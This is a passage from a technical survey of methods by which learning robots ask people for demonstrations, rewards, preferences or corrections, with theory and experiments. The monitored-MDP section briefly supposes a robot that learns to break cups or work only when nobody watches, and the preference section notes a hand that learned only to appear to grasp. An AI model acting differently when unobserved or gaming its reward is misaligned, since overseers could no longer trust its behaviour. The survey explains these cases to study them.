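| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ halved the number of queries compared with asking at every step, but asking at random used slightly fewer than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and Anamika explain that the task is so simple that help is about equally useful at any time. They expect SPARQ to have an advantage in harder tasks, which may be true, but this experiment gives no evidence for it.

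The trigger also doesn't reliably distinguish a robot that is stuck from one that has finished learning. If the dishwasher robot puts every cup in drawer 6 on the first attempt, it can't improve, so it will start asking for help again. Muraleedharan and Anamika observed some queries after the arm had mastered its task. They suggest stopping all queries once the success rate has stayed high for a while.

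### Asking for a whole episode

A request for a single action can be awkward to answer. A user who comes in from the next room may find the robot's arm halfway to the drawers and not know how it got there. In *Give Me an Example Like This*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024) point out that systems often have to go back a few moments to show the person the context, which takes time. Their method, EARLY, instead asks for complete demonstrations from a particular starting position to the goal.

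EARLY measures uncertainty over an entire episode, using the *temporal-difference error*. At each step, this is the difference between what the agent expected and what it expects one step later:

δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

If the robot estimates its return at 0.5 before a movement and at 0.9 after it, with no reward in between, the error is 0.4. At least one of the two estimates must be wrong. The uncertainty of an episode is the average of these errors, ignoring their sign.

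The agent remembers its last 20 episodes. If the latest one ranks high enough in uncertainty, for example in the top 35%, the agent picks the most uncertain episode of the 20 and asks for a demonstration from the same starting position. In the kitchen, the robot might ask the user to show it how to put away a cup from the back of the lower rack.

Large errors are only a rough sign that a demonstration would help. If a wet cup sometimes slips at random, the robot's estimates will keep fluctuating even after it has learned the best way to hold the cup. EARLY could then use many of its demonstrations on wet cups.

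Hou and colleagues compared EARLY with an agent that asked about individual states, on three simulated tasks in which a point had to move around obstacles to a goal. A route-planning program provided up to 60 demonstrations. On the easiest task, EARLY needed about 40,000 steps to match the program, half as many as the agent that asked about individual states. On the two harder tasks, only EARLY matched it. Most of the other agent's demonstrations showed how to get out of places where it was stuck, whereas EARLY's showed how to avoid getting stuck.

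Eighteen people then used a joystick to demonstrate the easiest task. EARLY again learned faster, in about 54,000 steps on average compared with 69,000. However, the method assumes that the person can start from exactly the position the agent requests. That is easy in a simulation, but in a real kitchen someone would have to put objects such as cups back in place first.

### Paying to see a reward

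*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) describes a setting in which an agent chooses, at every step, which action to take and whether to see the reward. The agent receives the reward either way, but seeing it incurs a query cost, c. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward minus its total query costs.

The simplest version is a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. Suppose the robot hands the user either a blue or a green mug each morning. The reward is 1 if the user is pleased and 0 if not, and the robot only finds out by asking. Its *regret* over n mornings is how much worse it does than if it had known the better mug from the start:

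regret = expected sum of (average reward of the best mug − reward received + c if it asked)

In an ordinary bandit problem, where the agent observes rewards without penalty, the best algorithms keep worst-case regret to about n^(1/2). When each observation carries a penalty, worst-case regret grows as n^(2/3), because telling similar options apart incurs large penalties.

To see why, let Δ be the gap between the average rewards of the two mugs. Detecting this gap takes about 1/Δ² observations. If observing rewards carries no penalty, the robot loses reward while learning only when it hands over the worse mug, and it loses Δ on average each time. The total loss from learning is therefore about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ. If the robot never learns which mug is better, it can lose up to nΔ. Regret is highest when these two losses are equal, because a larger gap takes fewer observations to detect and a smaller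 gap loses less reward if ignored. They are equal when Δ = 1/n^(1/2), which makes the regret about n^(1/2).

If each observation costs c, learning costs about c/Δ², however similar the mugs are. This equals nΔ when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and the regret is then

n × (c/n)^(1/3) = c^(1/3) n^(2/3)

With c = 1, and leaving out constant factors, the regret over 10,000 rounds is 464 instead of 100. Over a million rounds, it is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

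Krueger and colleagues also show that the best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If the robot doesn't ask today, it will know no more tomorrow and have fewer mornings left to use an answer, so a question that isn't worth asking today won't be worth asking later.

This argument assumes that the average rewards never change, but people's tastes do change. Cobot's developers found that jokes that had been fun became irritating. A robot that has stopped asking would not learn that the user no longer likes the blue mug.

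### Why looking one answer ahead isn't enough

Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent stops asking too early if it asks only when the next answer is worth the burden of getting it, because a single answer usually doesn't change which option looks best.

Suppose the robot has asked ten times about each mug. Blue pleased the user six times and green five times, so their averages are 0.6 and 0.5. One more good answer about green would raise its average to 6/11 = 0.55, still below blue's 0.6. One more bad answer about blue would lower its average to 0.55, still above green's 0.5. The robot would still choose blue either way, so asking again appears to be worth nothing. Under this rule the robot never asks again, even if thousands of mornings remain and green is the better mug. Three more good answers in a row about green would have raised its average to 8/13 = 0.62 and changed the robot's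 choice.

The *mind-changing cost heuristic* therefore estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change the agent's mind. If T is the number of times the agent has seen the reward of the rival option and Δ is the estimated gap, the number is

m = 2 × ((T + 1) × Δ)²

rounded up, and at least 1. With several rivals, the rule uses the one that needs the fewest queries. In the example above, m is 2 × 1.1² = 2.42, which rounds up to 3, the same as counting by hand. The agent asks if

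c × m < α × (expected regret of committing to the best option now)

where α is a constant that makes the agent more or less willing to ask.

Suppose α is 1, the cost of a query is 2, the gap is 0.1, and the agent has seen the rival's reward 9 times. Then m is 2 × (10 × 0.1)² = 2, so changing the agent's choice would take two queries at a total cost of 4. The agent should ask if committing now would lose an expected 20, but commit if it would lose only 2. The same uncertainty can lead to either loss, because an expected loss of 0.02 per morning adds up to 20 if 1,000 mornings remain, but to 2 if 100 remain.

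In simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule was never quite the best, but it worked reasonably well with both a moderate and a high query cost. Some other strategies ignored the cost and did badly at costs they weren't suited to. The rule was also much less sensitive to the choice of α than another strategy was to the fixed time at which it stopped asking.

### Some rewards aren't worth knowing

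In tasks with more than one state, an agent can make fewer queries by asking only about rewards that could affect its decisions. Every way of putting away a cup starts with opening the dishwasher, so the robot gains nothing by asking how much the user likes that step. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the opening position in chess, which occurs no matter how the agent plays. The agent can also learn how its actions change the environment without making any queries, so it may be best to explore the kitchen first and ask about rewards later.

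One of their algorithms estimates how much an agent's return per episode would rise if it knew a particular reward exactly. It then decides how often to ask about that reward:

number of queries = k × episodes left × value of knowing the reward / c

Here k is a constant, usually 1. If knowing the reward for drawer 6 would raise the return by 0.01 per cup, 1,000 cups remain, and each query costs 2, the robot asks five times.

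This algorithm did well in an environment where the agent couldn't avoid most states. In another, a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it asked too often and did worse than algorithms that chose a single number of queries for all states. When the penalty for each query was high, an agent that never asked did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues caution that these small simulations aren't a rigorous test. They also assume that the reward arrives immediately, which requires someone to be available at every step. Being on call is a burden even if the agent asks nothing, and c doesn't include it.

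### Rewards that go unseen

Whether an agent sees a reward often depends on more than its own choice. The user may be at work on weekdays, or a camera may cover only half the kitchen. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes such situations by adding a *monitor* to the usual model. The monitor determines whether the agent sees the environment reward or a blank. It can have states, such as "the user is at home", and the agent may influence it, for example by ringing a bell and taking a penalty for doing so. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent can always see the reward by taking a penalty of c.

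The agent's goal includes the rewards it doesn't see, so it matters how the agent interprets a missing reward. Suppose the user is home to give rewards only on weekends, and breaking a cup has a reward of −1 on any day. If the agent treats missing rewards as 0, it will learn that cups are safe to break on weekdays. It may even learn to unload the dishwasher only when nobody is home. If it instead learns a model of the rewards from the ones it sees, it can apply the −1 from Saturday to breaking a cup on Monday.

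This requires the agent to see each relevant reward at least sometimes. If the user never looks into the cellar, the robot can't learn from rewards whether to store cups there, however long it trains. It would have to assume something about the rewards it can't see, such as that they are the same as upstairs.

### Asking which of two clips is better

Learning from preference comparisons also involves asking during training. In the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, three processes run at the same time:

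1. The agent acts and improves its policy, using rewards that a learned model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, one to two seconds long, and a person says which clip in each pair is better.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

To choose the pairs, the program trains several reward models on different samples of the answers. It generates many candidate pairs, uses each model to predict which clip the person will prefer, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose three models put the probability that the person prefers the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The variance is 0.11, so the pair is a good candidate. If all three predict 0.5, the variance is zero. Each model rates the clips about equally good, so the person's answer would add little information.

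The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. People gave about 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to give. It would be hard to write a reward function for backflips.

It is less clear that choosing pairs on which the models disagreed contributed to this. When Christiano and colleagues chose pairs at random instead, the agent did better on some tasks. They call their rule a crude approximation and say that the program should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the answer. The models' disagreement shows which answers are hard to predict, but not which would change the agent's behaviour. For example, the robot's models might disagree strongly about two clumsy ways of lifting a cup, even though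 the robot will never use either way again. Disagreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that all the models share, as when a simulated hand learned only to appear to grasp an object.

The timing of the questions mattered more. In one comparison, the agents got all their answers at the start of training and then relied on the reward model trained on those answers. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies became very long. The early answers don't cover what an agent does after its behaviour has changed.

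Developers of language models face the same choice of questions, but the model can easily generate many answers to one prompt. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of selecting two of these answers for a rater to compare. The most successful method draws two reward models at random from those that fit the ratings so far, and shows the rater the answer that each one scores highest. Both answers are therefore good according to at least one plausible model, so the rater doesn't waste time on two bad answers that happen to be hard to rank.

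Choosing pairs of answers with uncertainty in mind took far fewer comparisons to reach a given quality of answers than choosing them without regard to it. But a program simulated the raters, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would cope with the selected pairs. Two plausible favourites may be harder to compare than two random answers, and people might make more mistakes or take longer over each comparison.

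### What being asked costs a person

An agent with a fixed query cost counts every question as equally annoying. User studies suggest that the burden on the teacher depends on how the agent asks, and that answering questions can even be easier than teaching without them.

People first have to recognise that the agent is asking. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes a pilot study in which nine people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise arrangements of coloured paper shapes. Simon couldn't speak, so it requested an example by pointing at the piece to replace, looking towards a group of shapes and lighting up its ears in the colour it wanted. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures misunderstood them, and some took red ears as a sign of anger.

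The two people who understood the gestures taught Simon with an average accuracy of 94% in 20 minutes. The five who misunderstood them reached 71% in 32 minutes. Two others, whom Simon never asked anything, reached 80% in 25 minutes. These groups are too small to prove anything, but an unclear question may well be worse than none. Chao and colleagues think that people who saw the gestures stopped teaching systematically because they relied on the robot to keep track of what it knew.

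In the main study, Simon could speak. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, asked 24 people to teach it four concepts, such as a "house", which is a pink triangle on top of a square. Simon kept a list of all the definitions that fitted the examples so far and asked about an arrangement on which they disagreed. Each person taught Simon in four ways:

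- Simon never asked.
- Simon asked after every example.
- Simon asked only after an example that taught it nothing, or when few informative examples were left.
- Simon asked only when the person said, "Do you have any questions?"

When Simon never asked questions, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. People found it hard to keep track of which of the 552 possible arrangements they had covered, and they tended to overestimate how much Simon had learned. Simon learned more accurately and from fewer examples in all three versions with questions, and those versions did about equally well. People also found Simon more intelligent and more enjoyable to teach when it asked questions.

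Part of the improvement could be due to practice, because everyone started with the version in which Simon never asked. Each version also had its own concept, and people found some concepts easier than others. These problems affect the comparison of results more than they affect people's comments on being asked.

When Simon asked after every example, one person found teaching "really easy because I didn't have to think", but others felt bombarded with questions or thought they no longer had much of a role. When people had to choose between the two less insistent versions, two thirds preferred to invite questions themselves, though some people forgot to do so. The rest preferred to let Simon decide, which took less effort.

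People answered a smaller share of the questions when there were fewer of them, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues expected. One reason was that the robot, Simon, could ask to replace only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask a useless question before a useful one. This was more common in the versions where it asked less often, and many people noticed and ignored such questions. They may also have been following their own plan by then, which a sudden question would interrupt.

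Simon's questions didn't save people any time, because people kept teaching after the robot had learned the concept. A robot that asks fewer questions therefore also needs to show when it has no more to ask. One person in the pilot study was suspicious when Simon stopped asking, and gave it extra examples just in case.

Hou and colleagues' experiment with 18 people shows a larger saving. Everyone gave the same amount of demonstration in three ways: choosing the starting positions themselves, taking over when the agent was uncertain about a state, and giving the complete demonstrations EARLY requested.

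| | People choose the starting positions | Agent asks about individual states | Agent asks for whole episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (average rating) | 9.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Time, relative to choosing for themselves | 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Deciding what to demonstrate was evidently work in itself. Half the participants tried to spread their starting positions evenly, and four looked for "critical" positions from which several paths to the goal might be equally good. EARLY made that decision for them, without the frequent changes of control that made questions about individual states so slow. The three methods did not differ significantly on the other workload scales, such as effort and frustration. All the participants had some experience with machine learning and had set aside time to sit at a screen and answer.

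A user in the next room hasn't set aside time to answer the robot's questions. A question about a cup disturbs the user little if they are already in the kitchen and much more if it interrupts a phone call, so the robot could save its questions until the user comes in for coffee. Krueger and colleagues suggest letting a person set the query cost according to the situation, and the teachers of the robot Simon did something similar when they invited its questions. The robot could also ask what Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, call *feature queries*, which ask about a property of the task instead of requesting a label or a demonstration. If the robot asks whether a cup's colour matters and the user says no, it doesn't have to ask again about each mug.

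## Is help during learning worth more than demonstrations collected beforehand?

A user with an hour to teach a robot could record demonstrations beforehand or correct the robot's mistakes as it learns. The original DAgger bounds are better for correction, because the loss from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the episode length, while DAgger's grows at most in proportion to it. These bounds apply to only two algorithms and don't rule out a better way of using stored demonstrations. Since 2020, theorists have studied how well any algorithm could do with each kind of data, and robotics researchers have gathered evidence on how much people's corrections help in practice.

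### Mistakes that someone can undo

*On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares a learner that has recordings of N episodes with one that acts for N episodes and can ask for the supervisor's action in every state it reaches. A learner's *shortfall* is the supervisor's expected return minus the learner's. With S possible states, T steps per episode and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the shortfall of behaviour cloning is at most about ST²/N. In the worst case, the shortfall still grows with T² even if the learner can ask for the supervisor's actions.

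Help during learning is least useful when a mistake can't be undone. If the robot drops a cup at the start and it breaks, the robot can ask the user what to do with the pieces, but no answer will get the cup into drawer 6. The useful labels show how to hold the cup, and the demonstrations collected beforehand already contain those.

Interaction helps when mistakes are *recoverable*, which means that u from the DAgger bound, the most that one wrong action can cost, is small. In terms of Q-values:

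Q(s, π*(s)) − Q(s, a) ≤ u

Here π*(s) is the supervisor's action in state s, a is any other action, and the Q-values assume that the supervisor acts from then on. When a trained robot chose among the eight drawers, choosing a wrong drawer first had an advantage of −0.10, so u is 0.1 for that choice.

When mistakes are recoverable, the learner that asks can reduce its shortfall to about uST/N, but no algorithm that has only recordings can guarantee a shortfall below about ST²/N. Suppose there are 10 states (S) and 100 steps (T), and u is 2. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 interactive episodes (N) guarantee a shortfall of at most 2, while the same guarantee requires 50,000 recorded ones.

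Help during learning is less beneficial when the learner takes longer to recover from mistakes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that if recovery takes k steps, DAgger's loss can grow as kTε, where T is the length of the task and ε is the learner's error rate. If recovery is impossible, the loss can reach T²ε for every algorithm. According to *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), the learner would have to make errors less often as the task gets longer to prevent this quadratic growth. For example, a robot carrying a fragile cup for 1,000 steps instead of 100 would need a tenth of the error rate at each step.

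### When recordings are enough

The figure of 50,000 recordings is for a learner that treats every step as a separate problem. Such a learner can't use what the user did in some state at step 30 to choose an action in the same state at step 31. Real robots rarely learn this way, because one neural network usually chooses the action at every step.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that behaviour cloning can do much better when the steps share one set of parameters. They study cloning with the *log loss*, a common choice in practice, which adds up the following over all the recorded steps:

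log(1 / π(a|s))

The loss is small if the policy gave the supervisor's action a high probability, so minimizing it means choosing the policy under which the recordings were most likely. If the learner chooses among M candidate policies, and n is the number of recordings, then with probability 1 − δ

shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode. The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound. With R = 1, 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.085, whether putting a cup away takes ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the task, which is the growth rate that had seemed to require interaction.

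The older analysis was too pessimistic because it combined two situations that can't occur together. Suppose a policy is wrong in one step out of 1,000. If the errors are spread out evenly, about one in ten episodes of 100 steps contains an error. Such a policy would contradict about 100 of the 1,000 recordings, so the learner would never choose it. A policy can match all the recordings if its errors fall in the same rare episodes, but then it fails in only about one episode in 1,000.

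The proof also deals with distribution shift. The learner and the supervisor visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree during an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. The learner can estimate this probability from the supervisor's recordings. An episode in which they disagree loses at most R.

Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction can't improve on this in general. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a mistake is easy to undo (u = 1). On this task, any algorithm can have a shortfall proportional to T/n, whether or not it asks questions. In experiments with a simulated walking robot, the shortfall after a given number of recordings was about the same for 50-step episodes as for 500-step ones.

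The bound depends on three assumptions:

- The steps share parameters, so that the number of candidate policies doesn't explode as the task gets longer. If every step has its own policy, the T² comes back and interaction can help again.
- The supervisor always does the same thing in the same state. If they vary, the shortfall may shrink only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. Interaction doesn't improve this in general either.
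- One of the candidate policies matches the supervisor exactly. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) calls a problem *agnostic* if the learner can't assume this.

The last assumption is the most doubtful in a kitchen. If the user can see that drawer 6 is already full but the robot's camera can't, no policy based on the camera images will match the user. The robot will then make some errors, and more recordings of perfect behaviour won't show it what to do after an error. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help with practical problems like this, which they say the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to describe.

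### Paying by the label

These results measure supervision in whole episodes, so an episode with 100 labelled states counts the same as an episode with one. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. They count each state-action pair in a recording as 1 unit of effort and each answer to a question as C units, where C is at least 1 because answering questions about the learner's states is harder than doing the task.

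Their algorithm, STAGGER, asks one question per episode. The learner acts, picks one of the states it visited at random, asks what the supervisor would do there and updates its policy before the next episode. With N answers, its shortfall is at most about uT × log(M)/N. The same budget would buy CN/T recordings, and behaviour cloning would then have a shortfall of about RT × log(M)/(CN). STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee if

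C < R/u

by a wide enough margin to outweigh the constants that these formulas leave out. If every one of 100 steps can earn a reward of 1 and u is 2, an answer is worth asking for even at many times the cost of a recorded label, up to a limit of about 50. When the robot chooses among drawers, R is 1 and u is 0.1, so the limit is about 10. If the robot can break the cup, u is also 1, and questions have no advantage even if they cost no more than recordings.

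STAGGER did as well as or better than behaviour cloning on several of four simulated control tasks while using half as many labels. It gained less on the easier tasks. The experts were trained neural networks, which always give the same answer and never get tired, so the experiments don't show what C would be for a person.

In an earlier experiment, Spencer and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a model car, and the person drove for 223 of the 560 steps and watched for the rest. If watching is as much work as driving, each labelled action took roughly 2.5 steps of the person's time. That is well below the limits of 10 and 50, though a supervisor who had to label isolated states without driving might need far longer for each.

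Recorded demonstrations can be combined with help during learning. Li and Zhang also propose WARM-STAGGER, which first rules out every policy that contradicts the recordings and then queries the expert to choose among the rest. Its guarantee is never much worse than that of either source alone, and they construct a task in which using both takes far fewer labels than using either one. Recordings help a learner that would otherwise begin by querying states that only an unskilled policy reaches, and queries cover the states that recordings miss. Most robot systems also use both.

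### HIL-SERL: an operator beside the robot

HIL-SERL is the system that most recent work on robot arms compares itself with. Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2025. It trains a policy for one task as follows:

1. The operator steers the arm through the task several times, and the program stores these demonstrations.
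2. The operator collects camera images of success and failure, and the program trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then supplies the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
3. The robot attempts the task while the operator watches. If it is about to fail, the operator takes control and later hands it back.
4. The program stores every step in one collection and copies the operator's steps into another, next to the demonstrations.
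5. It draws half of each training batch from each collection, updates the Q-values and the policy, and goes back to step 3.

The learning algorithm is *off-policy*, which means it can learn Q-values from actions that the current policy didn't choose. As in RLIF, the robot can therefore learn from the operator's corrections without copying them. Half of each batch is drawn from the human data, which gives the robot plenty of successes to learn from early in training, when it would rarely succeed by itself.

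Luo, Xu and colleagues report near-perfect success on tasks such as assembling furniture and fitting parts to a computer's motherboard, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task. On average, their policies succeeded about twice as often as the imitation baselines.

Those hours also require someone's attention. In two hours, an operator could record 240 demonstrations of 30 seconds each, not counting the time to put the parts back. Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that specializing a general robot model usually involves hundreds of remotely controlled demonstrations per task. HIL-SERL therefore doesn't clearly save human work compared with ordinary demonstrations, but it achieves a higher success rate for a similar amount of the operator's time.

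### Correcting a robot that already has some skill

HIL-SERL trains each policy from scratch, but many robotics researchers now start from a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. The VLA takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs short sequences of movements. It can often do part of a new task straight away, so people help make it reliable.

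In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a VLA that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections from people who take over by remote control. *ROVE* (2026) describes the method, called RECAP, and uses it as a baseline. In RECAP, a second network, the critic, estimates how well an attempt is going, and each sequence of movements is marked as good or bad according to its estimated advantage. People's corrections are marked as good without being checked. The VLA then learns to imitate all the sequences, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, the mark is set to "good". This lets the robot learn from failures without repeating them.

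Physical Intelligence reports that on some of its hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks finished per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The comparison was with versions of the model that did not have this extra training, so the gains reflect more practice and more human help as well as the method itself.

#### EXPO-FT: interventions save robot time

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA on eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg in a pan and knocking a pool ball into a pocket. The operator recorded 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, and supervised learning on these brought the VLA to a moderate success rate. During reinforcement learning, the operator could take over with a SpaceMouse, a kind of joystick that moves in all directions. The operator did this often at first and eventually not at all.

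At each decision, the VLA proposes eight sequences of movements, and a small additional network makes a slightly adjusted copy of each. The robot carries out whichever of the sixteen has the highest Q-value. After an average of 19.1 minutes of robot time per task, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials on each of the eight tasks. The VLA that had learned only from the demonstrations averaged 20.5 successes out of 30. HG-DAgger, which copied the operator's corrections, averaged 22.1, but its advantage over the demonstration-only VLA could be due to chance.

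Dong and colleagues then removed the operator's interventions on two of the tasks, picking up a cube and flipping the egg. The robot still reached 30 out of 30, but it needed substantially more practice. Halving the interventions had the same effect. On these tasks, correcting the robot sped up its learning but did not improve its final performance. If the same holds elsewhere, a laboratory could decide how much supervision to provide by comparing the cost of operator time with the cost of robot time.

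#### ROVE: clumsy corrections

*ROVE* tests a harder case, a humanoid robot with jointed fingers. To take over, an operator in a motion-capture suit and a VR headset has to match the robot's pose as closely as possible, while a supervisor decides when to switch control. Even skilled operators hesitate at first or pull the hand back while they get used to the robot's position, and a robot that copies everything they do learns to hesitate too.

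The researchers divide each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. The critic's reward is −1 per step, to favor speed, with a penalty of −500 for failing. The penalty also applies at the end of the adaptation stage, so that the critic doesn't assign high value to the operator's clumsy actions just because a recovery follows them.

The critic's estimate is also deliberately optimistic. Suppose that from a certain state, half of the recorded attempts finish in 40 more steps and the other half in 80. An ordinary estimate would be the average, −60. ROVE gives a weight of 0.7 to outcomes better than its estimate and 0.3 to worse ones, which makes the estimate −52, closer to what a good recovery would achieve. The advantage of a 16-step sequence is the rise in estimated value minus the 16 steps taken. If the value rises from −120 to −90, the advantage is 30 − 16 = 14.

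A robot started from about 220 demonstrations for each of two tasks, erasing marks on a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. It then had three rounds of 69 to 104 episodes each, in which operators took over when it was close to failing. They were in control 25.5% of the time on the whiteboard task and 4.5% on the toaster task. In tests, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task (20 trials) and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task (30 trials).

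In this comparison, HG-DAgger and RECAP learned from the same robot episodes as ROVE, so all three had the same human corrections. ROVE had the best average success. HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations, so copying people's corrections made the robot worse. ROVE's critic also learned from 180 videos per task of people doing the job with their own hands, which HG-DAgger could not use.

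#### BEE: corrections as a constraint

*BEE* starts from the observation that people correct some movements more consistently than others. In one of its tasks, plugging in a phone charger, the spread of the operator's corrections was about three times as large for the most variable joint of the arm as for the most consistent one. BEE learns to predict how a person would correct each movement that the VLA proposes, and how much such corrections vary. For each joint i, let dᵢ be the distance between the robot's chosen movement and the predicted correction, and σᵢ the predicted spread. BEE tries to keep the average of

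(dᵢ / σᵢ)²

below a fixed limit, 0.3 in the charging task, while reinforcement learning looks for the movement with the highest Q-value. Suppose there are two joints with spreads of 0.1 and 0.3. If the robot departs from the predicted correction by 0.1 in the consistent joint, the average is 0.5, which is too high. The same departure in the variable joint gives only 0.06. The robot therefore follows people closely where they agree and experiments where they don't.

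The other tasks were hanging up a bag of snacks, aligning a cloth with a frame and, in simulation, placing a bowl on a plate. The table compares BEE with RLT and DSRL, two other ways of improving a VLA by reinforcement learning. RLT also uses corrections but treats them as actions to imitate, whereas DSRL cannot use them.

| | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| VLA before reinforcement learning | 38.8% | – |
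| DSRL | 42.1% | – |
| RLT | 57.5% | 49.0% |
| BEE | 91.2% | 30.5% |

All three methods had the same number of robot episodes, 90 for each real task and 45 in simulation, but different amounts of human help. For charging and aligning, success refers only to the final, precise part of the task. RLT reached 97% on the charging task with about three times as much online data, compared with 58% at the common limit and 100% for BEE.

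### What the comparisons hold equal

The three most recent systems differ in how much human work came before and during reinforcement learning.

| | Before reinforcement learning, per task | During it, per task | Held equal between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPO-FT | 10–40 demonstrations | Takeovers during 14–35 minutes of robot time | Robot time |
| ROVE | 220–225 demonstrations | 232–270 episodes, with a person in control 4.5–25.5% of the time | Robot episodes and the corrections in them |
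| BEE | 200–900 demonstrations and about 20 episodes with corrections | 25 or 70 episodes, with a person in control for 12–65% of steps | Robot episodes |

Comparing methods at equal robot time makes sense if robot time is the main constraint, but it doesn't show whether an operator should spend the next hour on corrections or on more demonstrations. The amount of human control also depends partly on the method. Operators take over more often when the robot performs badly, so a method that learns slowly gets more help. BEE's lead over RLT is more convincing for this reason, since RLT got more help and still did worse. The comparison with DSRL is harder to interpret, because DSRL had neither the corrections nor BEE's algorithm.

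Hanging up the snacks shows how large the differences can be. The task takes 30 to 60 seconds, so 70 episodes last about 35 to 70 minutes. The person was in control for 17% of the steps with BEE, or 6 to 12 minutes, and 62% with RLT, or 22 to 43 minutes. But the operator had to watch throughout with both methods, so if watching counts in full, both took about the same amount of time. The earlier demonstrations took much longer than either. At 30 to 60 seconds each, 200 to 900 demonstrations take 1.7 to 15 hours. The corrections were a small addition to a large set of demonstrations, and none of these results suggests that corrections could replace those demonstrations.

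Researchers also have to run the competing methods themselves, and HIL-SERL shows how much the outcome can vary:

- Its own developers reported near-perfect success.
- Lin and colleagues measured 84%.
- Dong and colleagues measured an average of 18% on four tasks.
- *BEE* reports 0% on two tasks, even though the operator held control for over 90% of the training.

These results are compatible. Dong and colleagues let the objects start in a much wider range of positions than the original experiments did, and when they gave HIL-SERL more practice at picking up the cube, it went from 0 to 27 successes out of 30. The tasks in *BEE* last up to a minute, which is too long for a policy to learn from scratch in a few dozen episodes. A baseline's score therefore depends heavily on the training budget and the tasks, which the developers of the competing method choose. They also know their own system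 better and have more reason to tune it.

Three teams separately report that copying people's corrections can leave a VLA worse than before. This happened on both of ROVE's tasks, on two of the eight in Dong and colleagues' experiments, and on the charging task in *BEE*, where DAgger lowered success from 90% to 63%. The agreement between teams makes the finding more reliable, although some doubt remains because each team was promoting an alternative. The finding also agrees with the *Q-OIL* user study, in which the robot's own action was often at least as good as the correction. The theoretical results on interaction assume a supervisor whose actions are worth copying in every state. People don't meet that assumption when a humanoid is already off balance or a plug is a millimetre out of line.

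Teams avoid the problem of unfamiliar baselines when they change one part of their own system. The most informative such experiment here, EXPO-FT without interventions, suggests that much of the improvement over demonstrations comes from the robot's own practice. *ROVE* comes closest to comparing corrections with more recordings. Training the VLA on additional demonstrations improved it further, but it rarely showed the recoveries that ROVE had learned. For a task in which the robot often fails and can try again, this favours spending at least some of the human time on corrections. How much is unclear, because none of these studies tested different ways of dividing a fixed number of human hours between corrections and demonstrations.

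Such a study would also have to count human work other than teaching. In three of the eight EXPO-FT tasks, a person had to reset the scene after every attempt, and in two of BEE's tasks, an operator pressed a button to record that the robot had succeeded. These people would be needed even if nobody corrected the robot. If someone has to be there anyway, taking the controls for a few seconds adds little to their work, so even a modest gain in learning speed makes it worthwhile.

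## Can asking for help prevent irreversible mistakes?

No correction can mend a broken wineglass, so the robot has to ask before it acts, when nothing has gone wrong yet.

The robot can't learn to protect the glass by trial and error, because it would have to break a glass to find out that glasses break. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two actions, A and B. The agent earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes A. If it ever takes B, it enters a state where it earns 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. In a second environment, A and B swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, so no algorithm does well in both.

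Most guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or that it resets after every episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to meet these guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. This is harmless in a video game, where the player can start again.

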